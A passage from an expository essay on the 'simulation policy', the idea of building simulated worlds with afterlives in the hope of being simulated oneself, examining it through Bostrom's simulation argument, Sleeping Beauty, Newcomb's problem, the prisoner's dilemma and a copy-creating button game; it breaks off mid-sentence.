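# Committing to run simulations in the hope of being simulated well, and the prisoner's dilemma objection

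## The proposal and the ideas it uses

A simulation policy is a commitment to create simulated people and treat them well, made in the hope of being such a person oneself. For example, a civilisation that expects to own enormous computers one day might resolve to use them to simulate a thousand worlds much like its own, with conscious inhabitants, and to give everyone who dies in those worlds a long and pleasant afterlife elsewhere in the same computer. This would take a great deal of resources and bring the civilisation nothing in return. But the civilisation cannot tell whether it is itself one of somebody's thousand worlds, and it hopes that it is, under simulators who once made the same resolution.

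Versions of this idea have circulated online since at least 2015, when it appeared as an argument for expecting an afterlife. *The simulation hypothesis and the heaven clause*, an undated essay on the forum LessWrong, turns it into a rule for industry: companies that sell simulations to hedge funds and armies would have to give the inhabitants a peaceful afterlife once the client had its data. The essay concedes that the question of our own afterlife is presumably already settled. This is a difficulty for every version, because anyone simulating us has already made their own decision about how to treat us, and no commitment of ours can change it. Our commitment can at most give us a reason to think that they decided well.

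### The simulation argument

Why would anyone take seriously the thought of living in a simulation? The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisation at our level survives to a "posthuman" stage, where it has most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor-simulations, meaning detailed simulations of its own history, or variations on it, with conscious people inside.
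3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

The argument takes one assumption from the philosophy of mind, that a computer running the right processes would have experiences. The rest is arithmetic about computing power. Bostrom estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Such a computer could simulate all of that history in one second with about a millionth of its capacity, so a posthuman civilisation could run a huge number of these simulations using only a small fraction of its computing power.

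Let P be the share of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, I the share of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that an interested one runs. Then the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

(P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in ten survives (P), one survivor in a hundred is interested in running simulations (I), and each of those runs a million (N). The product is 1,000, so the simulated share is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. Since N could be far larger than a million, the share stays close to one unless P is extremely small (the first proposition) or I is (the second).

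Eight years later, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported a mistake in this formula in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*. The formula ignores the possibility that civilisations that never simulate anyone have far more people than those that do. If a trillion people live in a civilisation that dies out, and a billion live in one that survives and runs ten simulations of its past, the formula gives a simulated share of five sixths, but the actual share is 10 billion out of 1,011 billion, or about 1%. The three alternatives still hold with either of two repairs. One is to assume that the average populations of the two kinds of civilisation do not differ by an astronomical factor; a limit of a million to one is enough. The other is to compare only people at the same point in history, for instance those with the same birth rank counted from the first one-megahertz processor, so that longer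 histories don't count for more.

Bostrom does not conclude that we live in a simulation. In 2003 he thought it sensible to spread one's confidence roughly evenly over the three alternatives. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gave the third a "substantial probability" and declined to name a figure.

### What a decision to simulate is evidence of

A civilisation that runs many simulations is a counterexample to the claim that almost no civilisation becomes able to run them and then does so. Bostrom wrote that if ours turned out to be such a civilisation, this would be strong evidence against the first two propositions, and we would have to conclude that we live in a simulation. The simulation policy relies on this link, which treats our own choice as a sample of one from the choices of civilisations like ours.

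In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene (2018) argues that deciding to run ancestor-simulations raises the probability that one lives in one, and that deciding to refrain lowers it. He takes this as a reason to refrain, because simulators with limited computing power might shut down any simulated world that starts running simulations of its own. Hopes of an afterlife rest on the same inference, but with the guess that the simulators are kinder.

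Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that running simulations need not raise the odds of being in one. His example is a small tree of worlds. The base level, which no one is simulating, runs 100 simulated worlds, and each of these runs 100 more. That makes 10,100 simulated worlds, and the 99% of them at the bottom run no simulations. If all the worlds are equally populous, a person who knows only the shape of the tree should put the odds of being simulated at 10,100 to 1. If she then learns that her own world runs simulations, her odds fall to 100 to 1, because only the base level and the 100 worlds directly beneath it run any.

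Bostrom and Thomas don't really contradict each other. In the tree, the inhabitant already knows how civilisations behave, so she learns from the discovery only where she is. We don't know how civilisations behave, so our own conduct would be evidence about that as well as about where we are. The two effects work in opposite directions, and which is stronger depends on the size and shape of the tree, which we can only guess at and nobody can check.

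The simulation policy is somewhat easier to defend because a civilisation resolves to run simulations before it runs them. Bostrom expects that simulators would often halt or restrain simulated civilisations that use too much computing power, so most civilisations would be simulated and never run simulations of their own. Those civilisations could still have resolved to do so. Resolving to run simulations is therefore weaker evidence of being at the base level than running them would be.

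### Self-locating belief

A self-locating belief is a belief about who or where one is among several people with the same evidence. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows these rules. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

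"Halfers" answer one half. They argue that on Sunday she gave heads a probability of one half and already knew she would wake at some point, so she learns nothing new by waking. "Thirders" answer one third. They argue that, given tails, Monday and Tuesday look exactly alike to her, so she should think them equally likely. Given that it is Monday, heads and tails should also be equally likely, since the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. The three possible situations are therefore equally likely, and the coin lands heads in only one of them. Thirders add that if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads.

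Both camps can agree that, given tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely. Bostrom's simulation argument requires no stronger principle than this. His "bland indifference principle" holds that if you know that a fraction x of all people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no other evidence about whether you are, you should be x confident that you are simulated. He compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 30% of people carry it and you haven't been tested, you should be 30% confident that you do, however different you are from everybody else.

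If ten people wake in identical rooms and all know that nine of them are simulated and one is not, each should be 90% confident of being simulated. In a second case, a fair coin decides whether the nine exist. After heads there is only the unsimulated person, and after tails there are all ten. A halfer gives tails a probability of one half and being simulated, given tails, a probability of nine tenths, which makes 45%. A thirder treats all eleven possible positions, one after heads and ten after tails, as equally likely. Nine of the eleven are simulated, which makes about 82%. With a million simulated people instead of nine, the halfer's probability rises to just under 50%, while the thirder's approaches 100%.

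So how likely we are to be simulated depends partly on an unsettled question in probability theory. Lewis and Fallis (2023), in *Simulation and self-location*, use the analogy with Sleeping Beauty to argue that Bostrom's premises, combined with the orthodox way of reasoning about self-location, make it almost certain that we live in a simulation. Bostrom himself finds it only moderately likely. Thomas also gets high odds from modest premises, since a small chance of very many simulated people is enough. Suppose that, if we are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody simulates people like us and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then ten to one, and he proves that the odds of our being simulated are at least ten to one.

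### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

All of that concerns what to believe. The case for the simulation policy also depends on whether to act on evidence of this kind, which philosophers have mostly debated through Newcomb's problem. In this problem, there are two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor that is almost always right put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that you would take only that one, and left it empty if it foresaw that you would take both.

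| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act that causes the best expected results. Nothing you do now affects what the predictor did yesterday, so however likely you think it is that the opaque box is full, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. Under CDT, you should therefore take both.

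Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that one takes one box and $11,000 given that one takes both. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and at these stakes it would do so for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

Policy-level decision theories, such as updateless and functional decision theory, choose one rule for all the situations and copies of the agent it would apply to. The rule "take one box" makes people rich in Newcomb's problem, so these theories recommend it. EDT also recommends taking one box there, but it disagrees with them when the evidence is already in. In one variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it foresees that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing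 the million. Once you see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about what the large box contains, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. As a result, people who follow EDT hardly ever find the large box full. A policy-level theory recommends leaving the $1,000. A civilisation that somehow learned it was at the base level would be in much the same position. EDT would give it no selfish reason to continue with its thousand resource-intensive worlds, while a policy-level theory might.

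Simulations can raise a problem for CDT that the boxes do not. Greene imagines Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past life. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run it. Greene sets the value of running it at 1 if she is at the base level and −1 if she is in a simulation, and the value of refraining at 0. Under EDT she should refrain, because running the program would be evidence that the original Margaret also ran it, and so that she is probably in one of the simulations. Under CDT, what she should do depends on what running it would cause, which depends on whether she is simulated. Running it should seem more likely to kill her as she grows surer that she will run it, and safer as she grows surer that she will refrain. Greene notes that some causal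 decision theorists would say their theory gives her no stable advice, but he thinks running the program is plainly irrational.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives up 1 unit so that the other receives 3, while a player who defects keeps the unit. The first number in each cell is my gain and the second is the other player's.

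| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| I defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, I get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, I get 0 by defecting and lose 1 by cooperating. Defecting *dominates* cooperating, meaning that it is better for me in both cases. The other player can reason the same way, and if we both do, we each get 0 when we could have had 2.

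The dominance argument has the same form as the case for taking both boxes, and the philosopher David Lewis held that the two problems are the same. It compares my options while holding the other player's choice fixed, as CDT always does. EDT allows for the chance that the two choices are correlated. Here, the *counterpart* is the agent whose choice decides whether the policy works, such as the civilisation that may be simulating us. The *correlation* is the probability that the counterpart cooperates given that I do, minus the probability that it cooperates given that I do not. If those probabilities are 80% and 30%, the correlation is 50 percentage points. With a stranger who ignores how people like me think, it may well be zero.

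### Precommitment, and what the commitment is to

Precommitting means binding yourself now to an act you may later have no reason to perform. It is often rational even under CDT. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its prediction, a follower of CDT would sign a contract that fines her $5,000 for taking both boxes, because signing causes the predictor to put in the million.

If we have simulators, they chose how to treat us before we could commit to running simulations ourselves. Under causal decision theory, the commitment therefore has no benefit unless they are watching and ready to respond. Keeping the commitment is also a problem. By the time the civilisation has its enormous computers, it has already received any encouragement the commitment could give, and all that remains is to spend resources on the simulations.

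"Precommitting to be simulated" can mean quite different things, and an objection that defeats one version may not apply to another. The proposal at the start of this section commits a civilisation to creating *people like oneself*. The civilisation fills its simulations with strangers who live in roughly its own circumstances, and hopes that another civilisation has created it in the same way. That other civilisation is unknown and has its own history and reasons, so the proposal needs an argument that its choice would match ours.

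A person might instead create *exact copies of herself*, with the same memories and the same view of the room, and arrange for them to be treated well. Afterwards she cannot tell whether she is the original or a copy. If she is a copy, the person who decided how she would be treated had the same mind and was in the same situation, so the two almost certainly think alike. Margaret's case is similar. The simulated Margarets have slightly different pasts, but they all weigh the same program for the same reasons.

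Or one might let *another player run a simulation of oneself* and decide what to do after seeing how the simulation behaves. Newcomb's predictor could work this way. This doesn't require anyone to create a world or hope that an unknown simulator is kind. One commits to a way of acting that the other player can inspect in advance, and the person deliberating may be the simulation whose choice the other player is waiting to see.

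## The argument from building afterlives to having one

In 2014, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Simulation argument meets decision theory* asked whether we should commit to simulating our ancestors and giving each of them a pleasant afterlife when they appear to their neighbours to die. The commenter thought this might make it more likely that we have such an afterlife ourselves. They were fairly sure the argument contained a mistake but could not find it.

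A year later another forum member developed the thought at length in *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*. Calvin in the title refers to the Calvinists, who believe God has already decided who will be saved but go to church and pray anyway. The author did not think the conclusion was likely and asked readers to look for the flaw.

In the post's version of the simulation policy, the computer moves each simulated person, intact, at death to a second part of the same simulation, where they live for an extremely long but finite time with everyone who died before them. If we live in such a simulation, our own dead are already in its second part. The simulated people would be new individuals with their own history, not copies of anyone, so the argument doesn't depend on whether a copy of me would be me. Some readers thought the policy was meant to bring back the dead. One commenter does hope to do that,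 and gave the example of a grandfather who died in the 1950s and left some letters and poems, a few photographs and recoverable DNA. The post's author doubts that anyone could reconstruct a person from such remains, and added a clarification that the argument doesn't require it.

The builders never join the people they create. Set out in steps, the argument that they may still have an afterlife of their own is this:

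1. A computer can hold conscious people in a world like ours and give them a long, happy afterlife when they die there.
2. Enough people want there to be an afterlife that a civilisation able to build such worlds might well build a great many.
3. What our civilisation does, or is preparing to do, is evidence about what civilisations like ours do.
4. If civilisations like ours tend to build these worlds, most people in our position live in one, and we probably do too.
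5. So the closer we come to building such worlds, the more confident we should be that an afterlife awaits us.
6. If doing something would give us better grounds to expect an afterlife, that is a reason to do it.
7. So we have a reason to build such worlds.

Steps 1 to 5 make the evidential claim that building afterlives would be a sign that we have one ourselves. Steps 6 and 7 add the practical claim that we should build them because doing so would be such a sign. The author defends the evidential claim and stays neutral on the practical one, which appeals mostly to people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

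### Who would build them

Nobody knows whether step 1 is true. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) estimated a roughly 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if nothing halts technological progress in the next century. By "large" he means that they model at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. If they become feasible, he thinks it about 60% likely that people will intentionally run thousands of them, or 36% overall. He also gives 40% to people running thousands of them without believing that anyone inside is conscious, and those people would hardly think to provide an afterlife.

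These are one philosopher's rough estimates, and they cover simulations of every kind, but the argument depends on simulations of whole worlds with long histories and much longer afterlives. Saad's rule of thumb is that the more computing a kind of simulation takes, the less likely anyone is to run it.

Step 2 relies on two kinds of builder. Some would be one-boxers who want an afterlife and see building one as a way to secure it, much as a Calvinist sees going to church. The post cites a survey in which 458 philosophers with doctorates preferred to take both boxes and 348 preferred one, so such people are not rare. Others would build out of kindness, to give the inhabitants a good existence and to comfort the living with the thought that death may not be the end.

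The second group supports step 2 less than it seems to, because someone who simply wanted to create happy people could create them directly in the afterlife, without the wars and diseases of a first life. The first life's only purpose is to keep the inhabitants from telling their world apart from the builders' world. That is useful only to people who want evidence of an afterlife for themselves or for others around them. Step 2 therefore depends mostly on people who accept something like step 6.

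The author argues that even a two-boxer should become more confident of an afterlife when she learns that a determined minority wants to build afterlives. A two-boxer thinks that building them does nothing for the builders. But she knows that some one-boxers might build them anyway, for what she considers a bad reason. If such people exist here, they may also have existed one level up, and she may be living in a simulation they built.

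The author compares her to a spectator outside the room where Newcomb's predictor leaves its boxes. If someone comes out carrying two unopened boxes, the spectator should expect that person to be about $1,000 richer, and if they come out with one, $1,000,000 richer. She can still believe that taking both boxes is rational, because she isn't the one choosing. This part of the argument is sound, since it only requires that some people would build, whether or not they would be right to.

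A sceptic in the thread objected that people want all sorts of things, including the end of the world, a final death and a lot of beer, and asked why we should single out those who want electronic heavens. The sceptic added that present beliefs bear much more on the future than on the present. In the sceptic's example, the popularity of Islam makes a future caliphate more likely but is no reason to think Allah is watching us now.

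The author replied that God's existence does not depend on what believers do, whereas simulations made by people exist only if people make them. This answers the comparison to religion, but it answers less well the complaint about singling out one desire among many. The desire has to be common and last until the technology arrives, and the sceptic pointed out that nobody wanted to simulate anyone two hundred years ago.

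Simulators may also have different purposes. Greene considers whether our simulators would upload us to paradise when they shut our world down, and compares this idea to "speculative theology". He argues that moral beliefs already differ so widely that nobody can predict those of a posthuman civilisation. He notes that researchers have proposed simulations for studying criminal sentencing, and asks the reader to imagine an advanced version that simulates the jails.

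### A sample of one

The clearest statement of step 3 came from a commenter under the 2015 post, who set up two hypotheses. Under A, societies like ours generally decide against simulating their ancestors on a massive scale as their technology grows. Under B, they generally decide to do it, and they include blissful afterlives. What our society decides, and even which ideas are popular in it, can be evidence for A or B. We are likelier to have a simulated afterlife if B is true, so a society's enthusiasm for building afterlives can be evidence that its members will have one, without causing it.

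The strength of this evidence depends on how much the enthusiasm raises the probability of B and how much more likely an afterlife is under B than under A. Suppose that B starts with a probability of one in a thousand, that under B we almost certainly live in one of these worlds, and that under A we almost certainly don't. If widespread enthusiasm is twice as likely under B as under A, the odds of B rise from 1:999 to 2:999, and our chance of an afterlife rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. Building the worlds would be much stronger evidence. If building them is a hundred times as likely under B as under A, the odds rise to 100:999, and the chance to about 9%.

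The commenter thought that A was very much more probable than B, and that enthusiasm for the post's ideas would be only very weak evidence against it. He therefore expected a tiny update, and gave four reasons for doubting that our successors would ever run such simulations:

- They may never be able to. Civilisation could collapse, there may be a limit to the computing power that anyone can harness, or we may not be clever enough.
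- If they have that power, they would have better uses for it. Why put new minds in a "grotty" early twenty-first century when they could share whatever glorious virtual universe our successors live in?
- Information about people who died long ago is scattered beyond recovery. Reconstructing one's great-great-grandparents would be no easier than finding the oxygen atoms that were in Julius Caesar's last breath.
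- Our successors may resemble us as little as we resemble chimpanzees, and we feel no great urge to simulate our ancestors of five million years ago.

The clarification about new individuals removes the third reason. The author accepted the first and thought the argument was most likely to fail there. On the second, the author replied that creating such a world need not stop anyone from enjoying a virtual universe too, and that the builders would want the created world's inhabitants to be unsure where they were. This reply applies only to builders who want the evidence. The fourth reason also remains, although the author suggested that the builders might be people of the next century or so, who would still be much like us and would have lost friends just before the technology arrived.

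The sceptic asked how many "societies like ours" anyone had observed, and what the ones unlike ours looked like. The author had compared the case to guessing whether the Sentinelese, an uncontacted island people, practise cannibalism. We know nothing about them in particular, but we know that other human societies have done it. The sceptic replied that we can make that guess because we have many human societies to compare, but we know of only one civilisation and have nothing to compare it with.

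The one-civilisation objection weakens the evidential claim but does not refute it. The commenter with the two hypotheses conceded that a single society provides little information, and that any argument of this sort is therefore weak. How much information it provides depends on what one believed before. If someone starts out thinking that every share of civilisations building afterlives, from none to all, is equally likely, seeing one civilisation build them should raise her estimate of the share from one half to two thirds. But if her starting view is as firm as if she had already seen one builder among 1,000 civilisations, seeing a second builder should only raise her estimate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,001. So far we haven't seen even one civilisation build an afterlife, only a few people on a forum discussing it.

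Thomas raises the deeper problem that if we are in a simulation, we have no experience of the base level and no clear reason to expect it to resemble our world. He also points out that a discovery raises the probability that we are simulated only if simulated people are more likely than unsimulated people to make that discovery.

The plan has a partial answer, because its builders deliberately make worlds like their own. Suppose one in ten unsimulated civilisations takes up the idea of building afterlives, and only these civilisations build them. If six in ten of the worlds they build also take up the idea, it is six times as common inside these worlds as among unsimulated civilisations. A civilisation that takes up the idea should then multiply its odds of being inside one of these worlds by six. If the idea is no more common inside, the odds should stay the same. So step 3 works best if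 our simulators had the motive the post describes and passed it on.

The author used illustrative figures to imagine how a person's confidence that she is being simulated might grow. She starts at 1% when she has just learned of the simulation argument. Her confidence rises to 2% when she reads the post, 4% when a large movement raises money and lobbies governments, 20% when humanity has built the simulations but not yet turned them on, and 50% when they are turned on. It reaches 60% if there turn out to be trillions of simulations, and 95% if 99% of those go on to produce simulations of their own.

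The last of these steps is the most doubtful. In the tree of worlds that Thomas describes, only the base level runs simulations that run further simulations, so a person who knew this and saw her own simulations running others would conclude that she was *not* simulated. Without that knowledge she might still become more confident, but the steady increase the author describes is far from guaranteed. Evidence could also lower our confidence in an afterlife from the start. The author noted that if an enthusiastic reception for the post should raise it, a lukewarm one should lower it.

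One commenter objected to step 4 that if heavenly simulations were common, he should expect to be in heaven already. If the afterlife lasted a million times as long as the first life, only about one in a million of a simulated person's moments would come before it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence to be living through one of them. Whether this counts against the argument depends on which rule for self-locating belief is right. Bostrom's indifference principle compares only people with the same evidence, and residents of the afterlife presumably know where they are, so the principle excludes them. But if we should treat our present moment as a random draw from all moments that anyone experiences, the objection is serious, and it gets stronger the longer the promised afterlife is.

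### A sign of an afterlife and a cause of one

The sceptic's main argument was simpler. Our world either is simulated or it isn't, and nothing we do can change which. This has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the sceptic took both.

It doesn't affect the evidential claim. The author gave the analogy of a shuffled pack of cards, where the chance that the bottom card is the queen of hearts is 1 in 52. If you turn over 27 other cards without finding her, the chance rises to 1 in 25, though the bottom card hasn't changed. The commenter with the two hypotheses made the same reply. He had said that we are more likely to be simulated if societies like ours tend to build simulations, not that we could *make* it more likely. Some of those societies may lie in the past, one level up, so nothing has to act backwards in time.

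The sceptic's argument does count against steps 6 and 7. Turning over cards in the hope of a queen at the bottom only reveals which card is there. Under causal decision theory, a civilisation that builds afterlives for its own benefit is likewise only finding out about its own situation, at enormous expense. Another commenter criticised the practical claim by comparing the plan to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma and hoping that the other player will do the same. A different commenter defended it by arguing that all our copies decide alike, which gives us some control over how many of us are simulated. But the post's simulated people are new individuals and need not decide as their makers did.

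The first reply to the 2014 comment compared the plan to one man destroying evidence about global warming so that everyone else would predict a lower risk of catastrophe, which would not change the climate. Another commenter in that thread used the same comparison for a puzzle about pressing a button that creates copies of oneself, saying that erasing the strongest evidence of global warming from everybody's mind would make people expect less catastrophe without making one less likely.

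The comparison fails as an objection to the evidential claim. The man who burns the climate records learns nothing about the climate by doing so, and he has no reason to lower his own forecast. A civilisation that builds afterlives hides no evidence from itself and, if step 3 is right, gains real evidence that civilisations like it build afterlives. This is true even if it built them only for the sake of the good news, since builders one level up may have had the same motive.

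The comparison works much better against the practical claim, where it shows clearly why a causal decision theorist finds it absurd to work to improve a forecast. An evidential decision theorist can still resist the comparison. She would not burn the records, because burning them would not be good news about the climate, but she might build the afterlives.

Even a one-boxer has reason to donate only if her donation is good enough news about her own prospects to justify the cost. The author suggested that raising one's chance of a trillion lifetimes of bliss from 0.001 to 0.01 could be the best thing a selfish one-boxer ever does. But those figures assume a large shift in probability. Another commenter remarked that a vanishingly small probability multiplied by ten can still be vanishingly small. A single person's donation is also evidence mainly about what one person in several billion is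 inclined to do, and barely changes the outlook for the whole civilisation.

The post proposes a wager for two-boxers who are not quite certain of their view. Robert Nozick, the philosopher who popularized Newcomb's problem, believed that one-boxers would switch to taking both boxes if the transparent box held $900,000, and that two-boxers would switch to taking one if it held only $1. People seem to give some weight to both ways of reasoning and choose according to the stakes. So even someone who thinks it almost certainly pointless to act on this kind of evidence might build afterlives because the prize is so large.

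But a large enough prize can justify almost anything in this way, including opposite courses of action. In Greene's scenario, simulators shut down any world that starts running simulations, which is a reason not to build them. The post also mentions higher worlds that might punish lower ones for *not* building. We can only guess which simulators are more likely, so the size of the stakes doesn't tell anyone what to do.

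### The people in the first life

Another commenter replied to the 2014 comment that the plan would be cruel. Its builders would have to recreate a world full of unpleasant things they could easily have left out, just to make it indistinguishable from their own. Only people who cared about nothing but their own experience should accept it. The original commenter called this by far the strongest argument against the idea, but considered it a moral objection and not a flaw in the decision theory. If we were selfish in that way, it would still be rational to commit to the plan.

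The 2015 post is more hopeful about the inhabitants, suggesting that they could have a much better existence than children born on Earth. Most people would be glad to have a life of eighty hard years followed by trillions of happy ones. But the builders could provide the happy years without the hard ones. They include the first life for their own benefit, and simulating a thousand worlds with histories like ours would mean repeating the slave trade a thousand times.

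If the builders made the first life gentler, each improvement would weaken the evidence they want. If a civilisation that suffers from cancer builds worlds without it, the people in those worlds are not in the builders' position, and the builders can't be living in a world of that kind. Thomas mentions simulations in which only a few people are conscious and the rest are mindless figures. Builders could have such figures act out the worst suffering, but then anyone who really suffered like that could conclude that she was not in one of their worlds.

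The moral objection therefore also counts against the evidential claim. The argument requires simulators who are kind enough to provide a heaven but willing to put billions of people through something like human history first. The stronger the moral case against doing so, the fewer such simulators we should expect. Greene says that whether creating our world would even be permissible is an extraordinarily difficult question. If we decided that building was wrong and refused, our refusal would, by step 3, be some evidence that other decent civilisations refuse too.

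A commenter on the 2015 post worried instead that if many people want to build heavens, some will want to build hells. Saad lists several ways simulations could themselves be catastrophes, including simulations that people run as threats or out of malice, and research or entertainment simulations that go wrong. The post's author thought this danger made the plan more urgent, and that people who want a pleasant afterlife should try to have hells forbidden and build as many good worlds as possible, to lower their odds of ending up in a hell.

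This is right for the people who will live in future simulations, since more good worlds mean that a larger share of them live well. It is misleading for the builders. They are not in any of the worlds they build, so building good ones can't cause them to live in one. If they are in a simulation themselves, somebody else settled the proportion of good and bad worlds they might be in before they began building. They can only take their own generosity as a hint about that proportion, and the hint may be both good and bad news. A civilisation that finds heavens easy to build also learns that hells are easy to build. If that discovery doubled both a 1% chance of being in a heavenly simulation and a 0.1% chance of being in a hellish one, it would be good news only if the hell was less than ten times as bad as the heaven was good.

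## Making copies of yourself: the button game

The builders of an afterlife can only guess whether a civilisation one level up would choose as they do, whereas exact copies of one person all make the same choice. If the simulation policy fails even with this perfect correlation, better evidence about distant civilisations is unlikely to make it work.

*Simulation argument meets decision theory* describes a game of this kind. A woman stands at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer creates 1,000 identical copies of her, and each copy faces what looks like the same computer with the same two buttons. The copies' computers create nobody. She knows all this, so she can't tell whether she is the original or a copy. Every player is an egoist who cares only about what she herself receives:

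| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Pressing "sim" dominates. If she is the original, she gets 1 instead of 0.9, and if she is a copy, she gets 0.2 instead of 0.1, so she gains 0.1 either way. Several commenters thought this settled the matter and wondered why anyone had posted the puzzle.

But consider how much she should expect to receive. If she presses "sim", so does everyone else, and there are 1,001 players. One of them gets 1 and the other 1,000 get 0.2. She has no way of knowing which player she is, so her expectation is

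(1 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.2) / 1,001 = 201/1,001 ≈ 0.2

If she presses "not sim", there are no copies, so she must be the original and she gets 0.9. On this calculation, "not sim" is better by about 0.7.

One commenter worried that the calculation was circular, since the player's choice depends on how likely she is to be a copy, which depends on her choice. Another replied that she only has to imagine pressing each button, work out who she would probably be if she did, and compare the results. Evidential decision theory handles every problem this way, and here it recommends "not sim". Causal decision theory recommends "sim", for the same reason it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

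In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box end up richer, but in the button game, an original who presses "not sim" gets 0.9 when she could have had 1, and there are no copies to benefit from her choice. Nobody receives the extra 0.7, which is only the difference between what she expects when she is sure she is the original and when she is almost sure she isn't.

The game's inventor made this clearer with a variant in which the computer runs the simulations a year later. If the player presses "sim", she should be nearly certain that it is already next year and that she is a copy, and if she presses "not sim", she should be certain that it is still this year. But she can't choose which year it is, because pressing a button doesn't change the date.

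### Should duplicates divide their credence equally?

The figure of 0.2 depends on the assumption that the woman should consider herself as likely to be any particular copy as to be the original. The philosopher Adam Elga defends this assumption with a story in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is safe in his battle station on the moon and about to destroy the Earth when the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message. It tells him that the Force has made a perfect duplicate of him in a replica of the station, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider it equally likely that he is the duplicate or Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender.

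His general principle, like the one in Bostrom's simulation argument, divides credence equally among people who can't tell their experiences apart. It applies only to people you believe actually exist, so it doesn't require you to take seriously every brain in a vat that might have had your experiences.

Elga supports the principle with a thought experiment. Researchers duplicate a man named Al in his sleep, then toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, they let Al wake and keep the duplicate in a coma. If it lands tails, they let the duplicate wake and keep Al in a coma. Either way, someone wakes up with Al's memories. Elga argues that this person has learned nothing about the coin, because Al knew beforehand that someone would wake up in exactly this state, and so he should still give heads a probability of 10%.

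Now suppose that both men wake up however the coin lands, and let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al. The coin has no bearing on who he is, so he gives "heads, and I am Al" a credence of 0.1*a*, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" a credence of 0.9(1 − *a*). If he then learns that one of these two is true, he has the same evidence as the man who woke up in the coma case, so he should give heads a credence of 10%. That requires 0.1*a* to be one ninth of 0.9(1 − *a*), so *a* must be one half. The same argument works for any two players in the button game, so each of the 1,001 positions gets the same credence.

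Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that Elga treats uncertainty as if it were risk. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each slot a probability of one in 37. Nobody has a comparable reason to put a number on the chance of a nuclear attack this century. Weatherson thinks that a duplicate's ignorance of who he is resembles our ignorance about the nuclear attack. Symmetry requires the duplicate to treat the two possibilities alike, but he could do that by giving each a range of probabilities, such as 20% to 80%.

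Weatherson also rejects the step in which the man who wakes keeps his 10% credence in heads. He compares the man to Jane, who knows that Mack chose a horse by rolling a fair die but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed on two if and only if horse number two won, so her sharp credence of one in six about the die becomes as vague as her opinion of the horse. In the same way, the man who wakes learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

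Another objection is that if Dr. Evil made infinitely many numbered duplicates of a woman, the principle would require her to give every number a probability of zero, although she is certain that she has one of them. Weatherson concedes that this is not conclusive, since some theorists accept such distributions. The problem also does not arise with 1,001 players. Wolfgang Schwarz, another philosopher who rejects Elga's principle, objects that it might rule out in advance a live theory in physics, on which the world branches and some branches deserve more credence than others.

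If the woman's credence that she is the original is *p*, she expects 0.2 + 0.8*p* from pressing "sim". This exceeds the 0.9 she expects from "not sim" only when *p* is above seven eighths. So on evidential grounds she should prefer "not sim" at any credence below seven eighths, not only at Elga's one in 1,001. If her credence is as vague as Weatherson allows, and ranges from 0 to 1, the expected amounts don't clearly determine which button she should press.

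### Whose gains count

The players in the game care only about themselves. One commenter suggested a simpler version in which they all want the highest total for everyone. Pressing "sim" then gives a total of 1 + 1,000 × 0.2 = 201, and pressing "not sim" gives 0.9. "Sim" is much better, and a player's choice no longer depends on which player she is.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that in all such puzzles, what identical people should do depends on how they value one another, and that once we know this, we don't need to settle what each should believe about who she is. His anthropic decision theory uses the probabilities that an outsider would give, such as one half for a fair coin. It treats the decisions of identical people as linked, because they must be the same, and selects the option that best serves the person's aims. It is related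 to the policy-level theories and applies to puzzles about self-location.

His main example is a bet in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she pays £*x*, she loses *x* once after heads and gains 1 − *x* twice after tails. A Beauty who wants the highest total expects

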